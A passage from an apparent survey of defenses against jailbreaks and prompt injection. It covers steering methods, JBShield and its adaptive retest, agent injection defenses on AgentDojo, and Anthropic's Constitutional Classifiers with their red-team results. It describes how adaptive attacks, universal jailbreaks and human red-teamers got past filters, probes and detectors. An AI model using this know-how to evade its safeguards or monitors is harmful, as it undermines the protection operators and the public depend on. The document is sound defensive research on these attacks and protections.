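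None of 2,052 replayed human attacks reportedly succeeded against gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer. All of them had worked on other models in a public competition, but only 128 worked on gpt-oss-20b without a defense, so the other 94% would have failed anyway. With no successes among those 128, the 95% interval for the success rate of attacks that work without the defense runs up to 2.9%. Low transfer is normal for such attacks. Russinovich calculates that they transferred between the competition's own models only 14.3% of the time.

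New attacks worked better than replayed ones. A search that tried 24 wordings per case on gpt-oss-20b made the agent use a tool the attacker chose in 3 of 18 cases, and put a value the attacker chose into a legitimate action in 13 of 18. CounterSteer doesn't act on the user's own message, so these results show that a steering recipe can work on several models, but not that it would stop jailbreaks.

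### Conditional steering and its cost in false refusals

Constant steering toward refusal affects harmless requests too. Conditional methods try to avoid this. CAST steers only when a prompt looks harmful, and AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength to each prompt. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods and their own defense, also called TERM, against seven jailbreaks on three open models from 2024. They also measured false refusals on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table converts their blocking rates to attack success rates (ASR).

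| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | False refusals | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR | False refusals | Gemma 2 9B: ASR | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 5.0% | 69.7% | 13.7% |
| CAST | 36.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 4.4% | 65.9% | 18.1% |
| AdaSteer | 8.1% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| TERM | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 6.8% |

CAST cut attack success substantially on Llama but had almost no effect on Qwen, and on Gemma it raised false refusals by more percentage points than it lowered attack success. AdaSteer held up well on all three models. That result is fairly convincing because Dang and colleagues had an interest in showing that TERM was better. AdaSteer raised false refusals on Qwen but lowered them on the other two models.

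Dang and colleagues also compared TERM with AlphaSteer, a method designed to leave harmless prompts alone. Across six of the jailbreaks, AlphaSteer had an ASR of 8% on Llama and about 1% on the other two models. But Gemma refused 20.8% of one set of harmless questions with AlphaSteer, compared with 16.8% without a defense. It isn't clear whether Dang and colleagues ran AlphaSteer themselves or reused its published scores.

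### What TERM's headline result leaves out

TERM dispenses with the steering direction. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention while answering, compared with when it read the prompt. If attention stays unusually spread out, TERM weakens or reverses the change that one layer makes to the activations. If $R$ is that change, the layer's new output is

$$H_{out}' = H_{in} + \omega R, \qquad \omega = \max(-1,\; 1-\beta C),$$

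where $C$ is a running measure of the extra spread, between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. With the setting for Llama, $\beta = 9$, TERM starts to reverse the layer's change once $C$ exceeds 1/9.

In the headline results, TERM cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 85% to 97% on the three models in the table above. The reductions were smaller on the nine other models Dang and colleagues tested, ranging from 5% on Qwen3-8B to 77% on Qwen3-1.7B, with a median of 24%. Two of the nine had an ASR of about 5% without a defense, which left little to improve, but Qwen3-8B's ASR started at 33.3% and fell only to 31.6%.

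Average improvements also hide new failures. On Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had succeeded without it, but another 8.6% went from blocked to successful. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. TERM also raised the model's false refusal rate from 2.9% to 7.4%.

Dang and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model, and on Llama the choice strongly affected false refusals. TERM blocked 99% of attacks in one test whether it acted on layer 12 or layer 32, but it wrongly refused 1.2% of harmless questions at layer 12 and 98.8% at layer 32. A test that measured only attack success would not have shown this difference. Dang and colleagues compared settings on the same benchmarks they used for the headline result, and no other setting had a false-refusal rate below 1.2%, so the headline figure may be somewhat optimistic for new prompts.

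The undefended results for Llama are also odd. Without a defense, Llama blocked 57% of the prompts from AIM, a role-play attack, and none from Cipher, which encodes the request. With either of two weakened versions of TERM, it blocked no AIM prompts and 99% of Cipher prompts. These versions leave out parts that make the intervention strong enough to work, so they should behave much like no defense. The results may differ because the undefended tests used a different setup, which would make the comparison with TERM less reliable.

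Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven attacks, all fixed in advance, and left adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. Their headline result therefore gives little evidence of how well TERM would stop an attacker who knows how it works. JBShield shows how much an attacker's knowledge of the defense can matter.

### JBShield and its retest

JBShield looks for two signals in a prompt's activations, a "toxic" one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and a "jailbreak" one that separates disguised requests from plain ones. It computes a direction for each from about 30 examples of each kind of prompt, and scores a new prompt by how closely its activations line up with the two directions. If the scores are $s_t$ and $s_j$, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak only when

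$$s_t \ge T_t \quad\text{and}\quad s_j \ge T_j.$$

The rule ignores plain harmful requests, which the model normally refuses on its own. JBShield can also steer the model. When it detects the toxic signal, it adds the toxic direction, which should make the harm more obvious to the model. When it detects the jailbreak signal, it subtracts the jailbreak direction, which should weaken the disguise.

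JBShield's designers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against a version of the GCG attack adapted to the defense. Derya and Sunar retested it on the same model in 2026, using a new attack with full access to the model and the defense. Against detection alone, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on average over five configurations. With steering added, it succeeded 24% to 31% of the time.

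These percentages leave out the 4% to 12% of requests for which the attack search produced no candidate prompt. If those count as failures, the average against detection alone is 43%.

Detection failed in the retest because the detector flags a prompt only if it triggers both the jailbreak and toxic signals. Every attack prompt triggered the jailbreak signal, but at most about 1% triggered the toxic one. The detector therefore stopped almost no attacks, so most of those that failed must have done so because the model's answer wasn't harmful. Steering still helped because each correction depends only on its own signal, so JBShield could subtract the jailbreak direction even for prompts that the detector let through.

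Recalibrating JBShield did not stop the attack. Derya and Sunar rebuilt the defense with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 examples of each kind and reran the attack against each version. The attack succeeded 44% to 64% of the time against detection alone and 26% to 38% of the time with steering. Neither rate fell steadily as the number of examples grew. The 38% peak is higher than the 31% in the paper's summary, which covers only the main tests.

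The original 0% success rate may still have been accurate for the attack that JBShield's designers tried. They didn't publish the attack's code or describe it in detail, so Derya and Sunar couldn't rerun it. Derya and Sunar's own first attempts succeeded only 1% to 6% of the time, which alone would have seemed to confirm that JBShield resists adaptive attacks. The retest changed the attack but kept the original model, so it doesn't show whether JBShield would do better or worse on other models.

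Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which detects attacks instead of steering the model. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five tokens. It flags the prompt if the pattern of these 15 measurements is unusual for both ordinary harmless requests and plain harmful ones. An attacker can't evade it by suppressing a single signal, and the operator needs no jailbreak examples to set it up.

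With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that beat JBShield. Across nine standard attacks, RTV caught 90% of prompts on average, compared with 95% for JBShield, which had seen examples of each type of attack. RTV did much worse on fluent attacks, catching 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%.

When the researchers adapted their attack to RTV, it succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps. The successful searches finished much sooner than the average search, so running the same attack for longer would probably add few successes, though a better attack might add more. Only RTV's designers have tested it, and only on Llama 3 8B. They chose RTV's three layers for that model, so an operator would have to choose new ones for any model with a different number of layers.

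## Which defenses hold when the attacker adapts to them?

Few defenses tested against adaptive attackers hold up. In one 2025 study, adaptive attacks beat 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Another study's attacks beat all eight defenses it tested. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of trained filters that people have attacked for thousands of hours, have the best record. Attackers eventually got past those too, so whether the classifiers count as a success depends partly on whether making jailbreaks slow and difficult is enough.

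### Why testers assume the attacker knows the defense

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) applies this principle to language models. Secrecy protects an operator only until the secret leaks, and attackers can often learn how a defense works by trial and error. Many defenses are already public, because researchers publish their designs and companies release guard models for anyone to download.

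The retest of JBShield showed how much a determined attacker can change a result. Other experiments separate the effect of the attacker's effort from the effect of knowing how the defense works. MELON, which protects AI agents from prompt injection, relies partly on a hidden test prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' automated attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defense, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and code.

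Attackers can also gain more from knowing the defense than from running more trials. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared attackers who ignored the defense when choosing their attacks with attackers who took it into account. On Gemma 3, quadrupling the number of trials used to choose attacks raised the risk score remaining after the defense from 0.53 to only 0.57, while taking the defense into account raised it to 0.87. The pattern was similar on Gemma 4. On Qwen 3.8, knowing the defense didn't help much, and the score stayed below 0.05 in every case.

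Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box attackers can use the model's weights to calculate how a change to the prompt affects the output. Some black-box attackers see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, while others see only the final text.

Budgets vary even more. GCG, the attack that optimizes a string of gibberish, normally queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times for one string. Nasr and colleagues stopped their automated search after 800 queries per scenario. They generally assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defense, not how much computing power it would take.

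### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations had four methods of attack, and used the ones they thought most likely to work against each defense. Gradient-based attacks use the model's weights to optimize a prompt. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. In evolutionary search, a language model keeps improving the most promising attempts. The fourth method was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat defended agents for $20,000 in prizes.

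Three of the 12 defenses retrain the model, so they aren't inference-time defenses. Of the other nine, only RPO, an optimized safety prompt, was tested against jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning attacks broke it on 98% of HarmBench requests, and gradient-based attacks did so on 96%. Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector, missed almost no attacks in its own paper, but Nasr and colleagues got past it and made the model perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

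The remaining seven defenses protect agents from prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks such as handling messages and travel plans. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with their adaptive search on two models from 2025.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
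|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after retrieved text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
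| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A team that used only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

Some defenses failed even when the attack didn't adapt. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting, Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues mention fixed-attack success rates as low as 1% for the prompt-based defenses, but that figure comes from Spotlighting on a model that developers had already fine-tuned to resist injections. That model's rate was 5% without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model.

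Some defenses made the adaptive search less successful. PIGuard lowered its success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks. Spotlighting lowered it from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini without any loss of completed tasks. The Spotlighting result suggests that prompt-based defenses can add some robustness, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that they add none. The drop is too large to be sampling error across 80 scenarios, but it could shrink in a rerun because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary considerably.

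### How far the failures apply to jailbreaks

These results are weaker evidence about jailbreak defenses than the paper's title suggests. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary requests, such as one to send an email, whereas a successful jailbreak has to produce harmful content, which an output filter may detect.

Nasr and colleagues also caution against comparing the defenses with one another, because they were tested on different benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO on HarmBench and 71% of the time against PIGuard on AgentDojo, but that doesn't show that PIGuard is the stronger defense.

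They left out one promising group of injection defenses, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't add a step to a plan that already exists, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These defenses work only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, and they offer no obvious protection against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user who gives the agent its task.

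Most of the successful searches needed relatively few queries, so the large budget is a weaker objection than it seems. On Gemini, successful searches needed a median of 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 with no defense and 110 with MELON. These medians exclude the scenarios where the search never succeeded.

People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, and the best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%. The organizers didn't tell participants that there might be a defense, and participants adapted by watching what the agent did. Their success therefore doesn't measure what people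 could do with full knowledge of the defense.

### The eight agent defenses

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested a trained detector, a language model prompted to detect injections, a perplexity filter, paraphrasing, fine-tuning and three changes to the agent's prompt. Only fine-tuning changes the agent's weights. The attackers had white-box access to the agent and the defense.

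The team ran 100 injection scenarios on agents built on two older models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. They left out two of the prompt changes on Llama because its conversation format already separates retrieved text from the rest. Without a defense, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Some defenses lowered Vicuna's rate substantially, in one case to 12%. Adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense on both agents.

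The trained detector, made by Protect AI, failed most clearly. It flagged 61% of the original injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. Nasr and colleagues also beat Protect AI's detector, using only its verdicts and confidence scores. Because the two teams used different attacks, models and benchmarks, their results are good evidence that the weakness is real.

It is less clear how much protection the other defenses still gave. Adapted attacks on the defended Llama agent succeeded far more often than the original attacks did on the undefended one, so optimization must have made the attacks stronger in general. The main comparison doesn't include optimized attacks on an undefended agent. If those attacks succeeded 95% of the time, a defense that reduced the rate to 55% would still be useful. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defenses affected harmless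 tasks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the strongest evidence that an inference-time defense can resist people trying to beat it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. One list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each kind of content, and the developers translate, paraphrase and disguise them to cover more kinds of attack.

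They then train two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the model once the estimate passes a threshold. On a sample of prompts from human attackers, the attack success rate was about 14% with the model's safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

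Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defense protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. The company described the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a harmful domain. To count as universal, a strategy had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

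None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard that required full detail, the most successful participant answered only six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues believe some of the highest-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to get long, loosely relevant answers past the automated judge.

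The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A second version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the paper reports only automated tests of this version. The evidence that the classifiers resist thousands of hours of attack therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version that is practical to deploy.

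In February 2025, a public demo let people attack a system that, like the second version, focused on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants got past at least one of eight questions and together spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. By the end of the seventh day, four people had, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case.

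Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, but in practice it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system after attackers learned to split up harmful requests or disguise the model's answers. The new classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes disguises easier to recognize. To save computing power, a probe on the target model's activations first screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores:

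$$z = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}.$$

The probe can raise many false alarms without causing refusals, because the combined score decides the cases that it passes on.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs on eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

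| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Compute, relative to previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
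| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities found in the previous generation let attackers get answers to all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that got all eight answered. They did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

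The final version is probably at least as robust as the previous one, but the counts are too small to show that it is better. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

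The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition of "universal". Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions, so it would count under that definition, but not under the standard they use for their main result, which requires all eight.

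The savings in computing power are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first paper's 0.38%. The drop is only about 32% when compared with the previous-generation system in the table.

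Anthropic designed these tests, paid the participants and judged the results. Outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, also attacked various versions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the program had found none for that version, so the lack of a universal jailbreak for the final version doesn't show that it would resist such experts. Later attacks have also bypassed deployed classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic paper, reports that one automated attack evaded them 92% to 100% of the time.

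### Does a higher cost for attackers count as success?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure in the way a good cipher is if an attacker can beat it in, for example, 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary GPUs. Anthropic has a more modest goal. It expects some jailbreaks to get past its classifiers but believes the classifiers make them far harder to find. The test results are consistent with both positions, because a defense can make jailbreaks much harder to find without being as secure as a good cipher.

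Researchers can measure the increase in effort. If an attacker spends an average budget $\bar b$ on each harmful request, *TRACE* (2026) defines the expected cost per successful jailbreak as

$$\hat c = \frac{\bar b}{ASR}.$$

The defense's effect can be measured by dividing the resources an attacker needs to succeed against it by the resources needed without it. The comparison requires equal attack budgets, but *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations don't enforce them.

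In the human competition, this factor varied widely. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, so the number needed per success rose from about 9 to 250. If each submission takes the same effort, the attacker's effort rose 28-fold. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%, so the defense did not make attacks harder. MELON slowed the automated search on Gemini far less than it slowed the human attackers, raising the median number of queries from 13 to only 20.

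The formula also assumes that the attacker must repeat the work for each success. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because the attacker does most of the work only once. If finding one takes 30 hours and it gets six questions answered, that is five hours of work per answer. If its discoverer shares it with a hundred people who each ask six questions, the average falls to three minutes. Making jailbreaks slow to find therefore protects better when the operator can detect and block one before it spreads.

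There is good evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find in some systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations. Several hours might deter a curious user, but not an organized group. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

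Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection can stop someone without expertise from completing a complicated process. They assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all the answers in a ten-step process would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But this calculation treats the steps as independent and allows only one attempt at each. A universal jailbreak that works at one step is likely to work at the others, and an attacker can retry a failed step or look up the missing information elsewhere.

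Complicated jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse, as defenders have hoped. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. But Zhu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve, and they advise developers not to rely on it. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33% of its performance, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8% at its highest reasoning setting.

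In an independent test from July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a project of the research organization FAR.AI, they tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of weapons and cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

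An experienced attacker found many more with 500 hand-picked combinations, 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but none for Claude or GPT. All of these attacks were static. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, but it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The results are for each company's whole system, so they don't show how much of the protection came from filters.

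Someone who gives up on jailbreaking Claude or GPT can switch to a model that costs only $58 to jailbreak, so one company's defense may prevent misuse of its own model without preventing the harm.

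## Does protection measured on one list of harms extend to others?

Protection can extend to harms that a defense's designers never tested, but an overall result rarely shows whether it does. In one 2026 experiment, steering directions computed from a single category of harm cut attack success in four other categories by 72% to 95%. Guard models have a more mixed record. They can score much worse on a benchmark that classifies harms differently, partly because they miss harmful content and partly because their developers and the benchmark's developers disagree about what is harmful.

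### What the lists include

Most jailbreak studies take their requests from a few public lists, which cover different harms.

| List | Harmful requests | Categories | Examples of what it covers | No category for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | None assigned | Cybercrime, discrimination, dangerous advice | – |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510, including 110 with images | 7 | Chemical and biological weapons, copyright, misinformation | Sexual content, self-harm, privacy |
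| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 | 10 | Fraud, malware, expert advice, government decisions | Copyright |
| MLCommons (2026) | 264 | 11 | Child sexual exploitation, defamation, self-harm, weapons | General misinformation, expert advice |

The lists also overlap, so good results on two of them aren't fully independent evidence. Only 55 of JailbreakBench's requests are original, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a 2023 red-teaming competition. MultiBreak, the larger collection used in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, contains 154 of 155 HarmBench intents and 42 of 43 from JailbreakBench. Category names can also be misleading, because that study merged its smaller categories and put self-harm under hate speech.

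The lists also come with different rules for judging answers. For nine of the MLCommons hazards, an answer violates the standard if it gives actionable help or endorses the harmful behavior. An answer that praises a violent crime without giving instructions would therefore be a violation, but a judge that looks only for useful instructions would pass it. Maple and colleagues left out specialized advice, such as medical or financial advice, because the standard requires only a disclaimer there, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore.

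### How the mix of categories changes the result

An overall reduction depends on how many requests the test takes from each category. If category $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the requests, and its attack success rate (ASR) is $\alpha_c$ without the defense and $\alpha'_c$ with it, the overall reduction is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_c w_c\,\alpha'_c}{\sum_c w_c\,\alpha_c}.$$

Suppose a defense cuts the ASR from 80% to 10% in category A, but only from 40% to 35% in category B. If A makes up four fifths of the test, the overall ASR falls from 72% to 15%, a reduction of 79%. If A makes up one fifth, the same defense cuts the overall ASR from 48% to 30%, a reduction of only 38%. Even if the categories have equal weight, A affects the result more because it has twice as many successful attacks to prevent. The overall reduction is then 62.5%, which is closer to A's 87.5% than to B's 12.5%.

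How much a defense can reduce attack success may depend heavily on the category of harm. On the eight open models that Maple and colleagues tested without an added defense, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crimes, but only from 14.1% to 16.1% for suicide and self-harm. For sexual content, the share fell from 20.3% to 17.7%. A defense that removed every disguise, so that the model responded as it would to the plain request, would cut attack success by 91% for violent crimes and 12% for suicide and self-harm, and would slightly raise it for sexual content.

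The hazard figures are rough. The 1.6% for violent crimes comes from three unsafe answers out of 192. Maple and colleagues also favored requests that most models refuse when asked plainly, so the rates may not be typical of each hazard. When they compared their automated judge with human labels, it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. That error rate must have been lower in the full benchmark, where the judge flagged only 18.7% of all answers to disguised requests, but it may still vary between hazards.

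### A steering direction from one category, tested on four others

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between harm categories directly in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They studied models that read both images and text. Adding an image to a harmful request often leads these models to answer when they would otherwise refuse. Their defense, JRS-Rem, uses a unit vector $d$ that points from the average activations for refused requests to the average for successful jailbreaks.

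For each new request, JRS-Rem runs the model with and without the image. If $\Delta h$ is the resulting change in activations, the part of it along the jailbreak direction is $s = \Delta h\cdot d$. When $s$ is more than 20% of the length of $\Delta h$, JRS-Rem removes that part:

$$\hat h = h - s\,d.$$

Wei and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of five categories in HADES, a collection of harmful requests paired with images. Each direction required 50 refused requests and 50 successful jailbreaks. They tested each direction on the other four categories with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023.

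| Category attacked | ASR without defense (%) | Animal harm direction | Financial harm direction | Privacy direction | Self-harm direction | Violence direction | General HADES direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 76.7 | – | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Financial harm | 90.7 | 25.4 | – | 19.8 | 24.6 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Privacy | 85.3 | 13.8 | 10.9 | – | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
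| Self-harm | 80.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 9.5 | – | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Violence | 92.0 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 13.0 | – | 14.0 |

The category the direction came from made little difference. Averaged over the other four categories, each category's direction did almost as well as the general HADES direction or slightly better, differing by at most 1.8 percentage points. The category under attack mattered more. Without a defense, financial harm and violence attacks succeeded almost equally often, but with one, about 20% to 25% of financial harm attacks still succeeded, compared with 13% to 15% of violence attacks.

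All five categories come from the same dataset, so the directions might share some feature of HADES's images and wording. A second test makes this less likely. Directions computed from two other datasets, MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K, cut the attack success rate on HADES from 84.9% to about 13%, almost as low as with HADES's own direction. On RedTeam2K, about 20% of attacks still succeeded with that dataset's own direction, so poor transfer doesn't explain the weaker protection there.

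The directions probably transfer because they represent how an image weakens refusal, not the topic of the request. Changing where the harmful content appears was a harder test than changing the category. When the text was vague and only the image revealed the harmful goal, JRS-Rem lowered the ASR on HADES from 67.0% to 35.3%. JRS-Rem does not defend against jailbreaks that contain no image, and Wei and colleagues tested transfer between categories on only one model.

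Examples of refusals also seem to protect against harms outside their own category. In the experiment on 82 models described earlier, the most widely useful example was a refusal of a request about economic exploitation, while the attacks came from 11 categories. In the same study, a model's answers to harmless prompts partly predicted how easily it would be jailbroken, about as well as its answers to a typical harmful category did. Both results suggest that a model's tendency to refuse is partly shared across categories. But the study averaged the defense's effect over all categories, so one of them could have had little protection.

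### Guard models under another policy

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) shows how much a guard's score can depend on the definition of harm. Qwen3Guard labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. The same model treats controversial prompts as harmful in strict mode and as harmless in loose mode.

The report measures performance by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, loose mode scored higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. The way a guard treats borderline cases can therefore change its F1 by 12 to 15 points on its own.

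The guard's headline average of 90.0 uses the better of its two modes on each of seven benchmarks. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard. An operator can reasonably choose the mode that fits its policy, but it can't choose by test score if the policy is new and it has no labeled examples.

*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing guards on five benchmarks with different harm lists. NeMoGuard ranked first on Aegis 2.0, which NeMoGuard's developers built, and last on BingoGuard. Rankings are more informative here than changes in a guard's F1 between benchmarks, because F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful. A guard that catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.86 if half of the items are harmful, but 0.71 if a tenth are.

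Researchers have to relabel the data under one policy to separate missed harms from disagreements. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabeled 32,460 items from nine datasets using one list of 15 categories. Even then, the three language models that applied the list gave different verdicts or categories for 38% of the items, and people had to decide those cases.

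Without further training, Qwen3Guard 8B was 76% accurate on the relabeled data and Llama Guard 3 8B was 70% accurate. After fine-tuning on seven of the datasets, they reached 89% and 88% on other items from the same datasets. Fine-tuning taught the guards both the new definitions and the style of those datasets, so the improvement combines the two effects.

The two remaining datasets are a cleaner test because their labels followed the same list but the guards hadn't trained on them. Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 91.3 to 36.9, though its accuracy was still 81% because most of these items were harmless. The published scores for the different guards together imply that Qwen3Guard caught at most about 35% of the harmful items. Apart from labeling errors, those misses are failures to recognize harm, much like those of probes on unfamiliar datasets.

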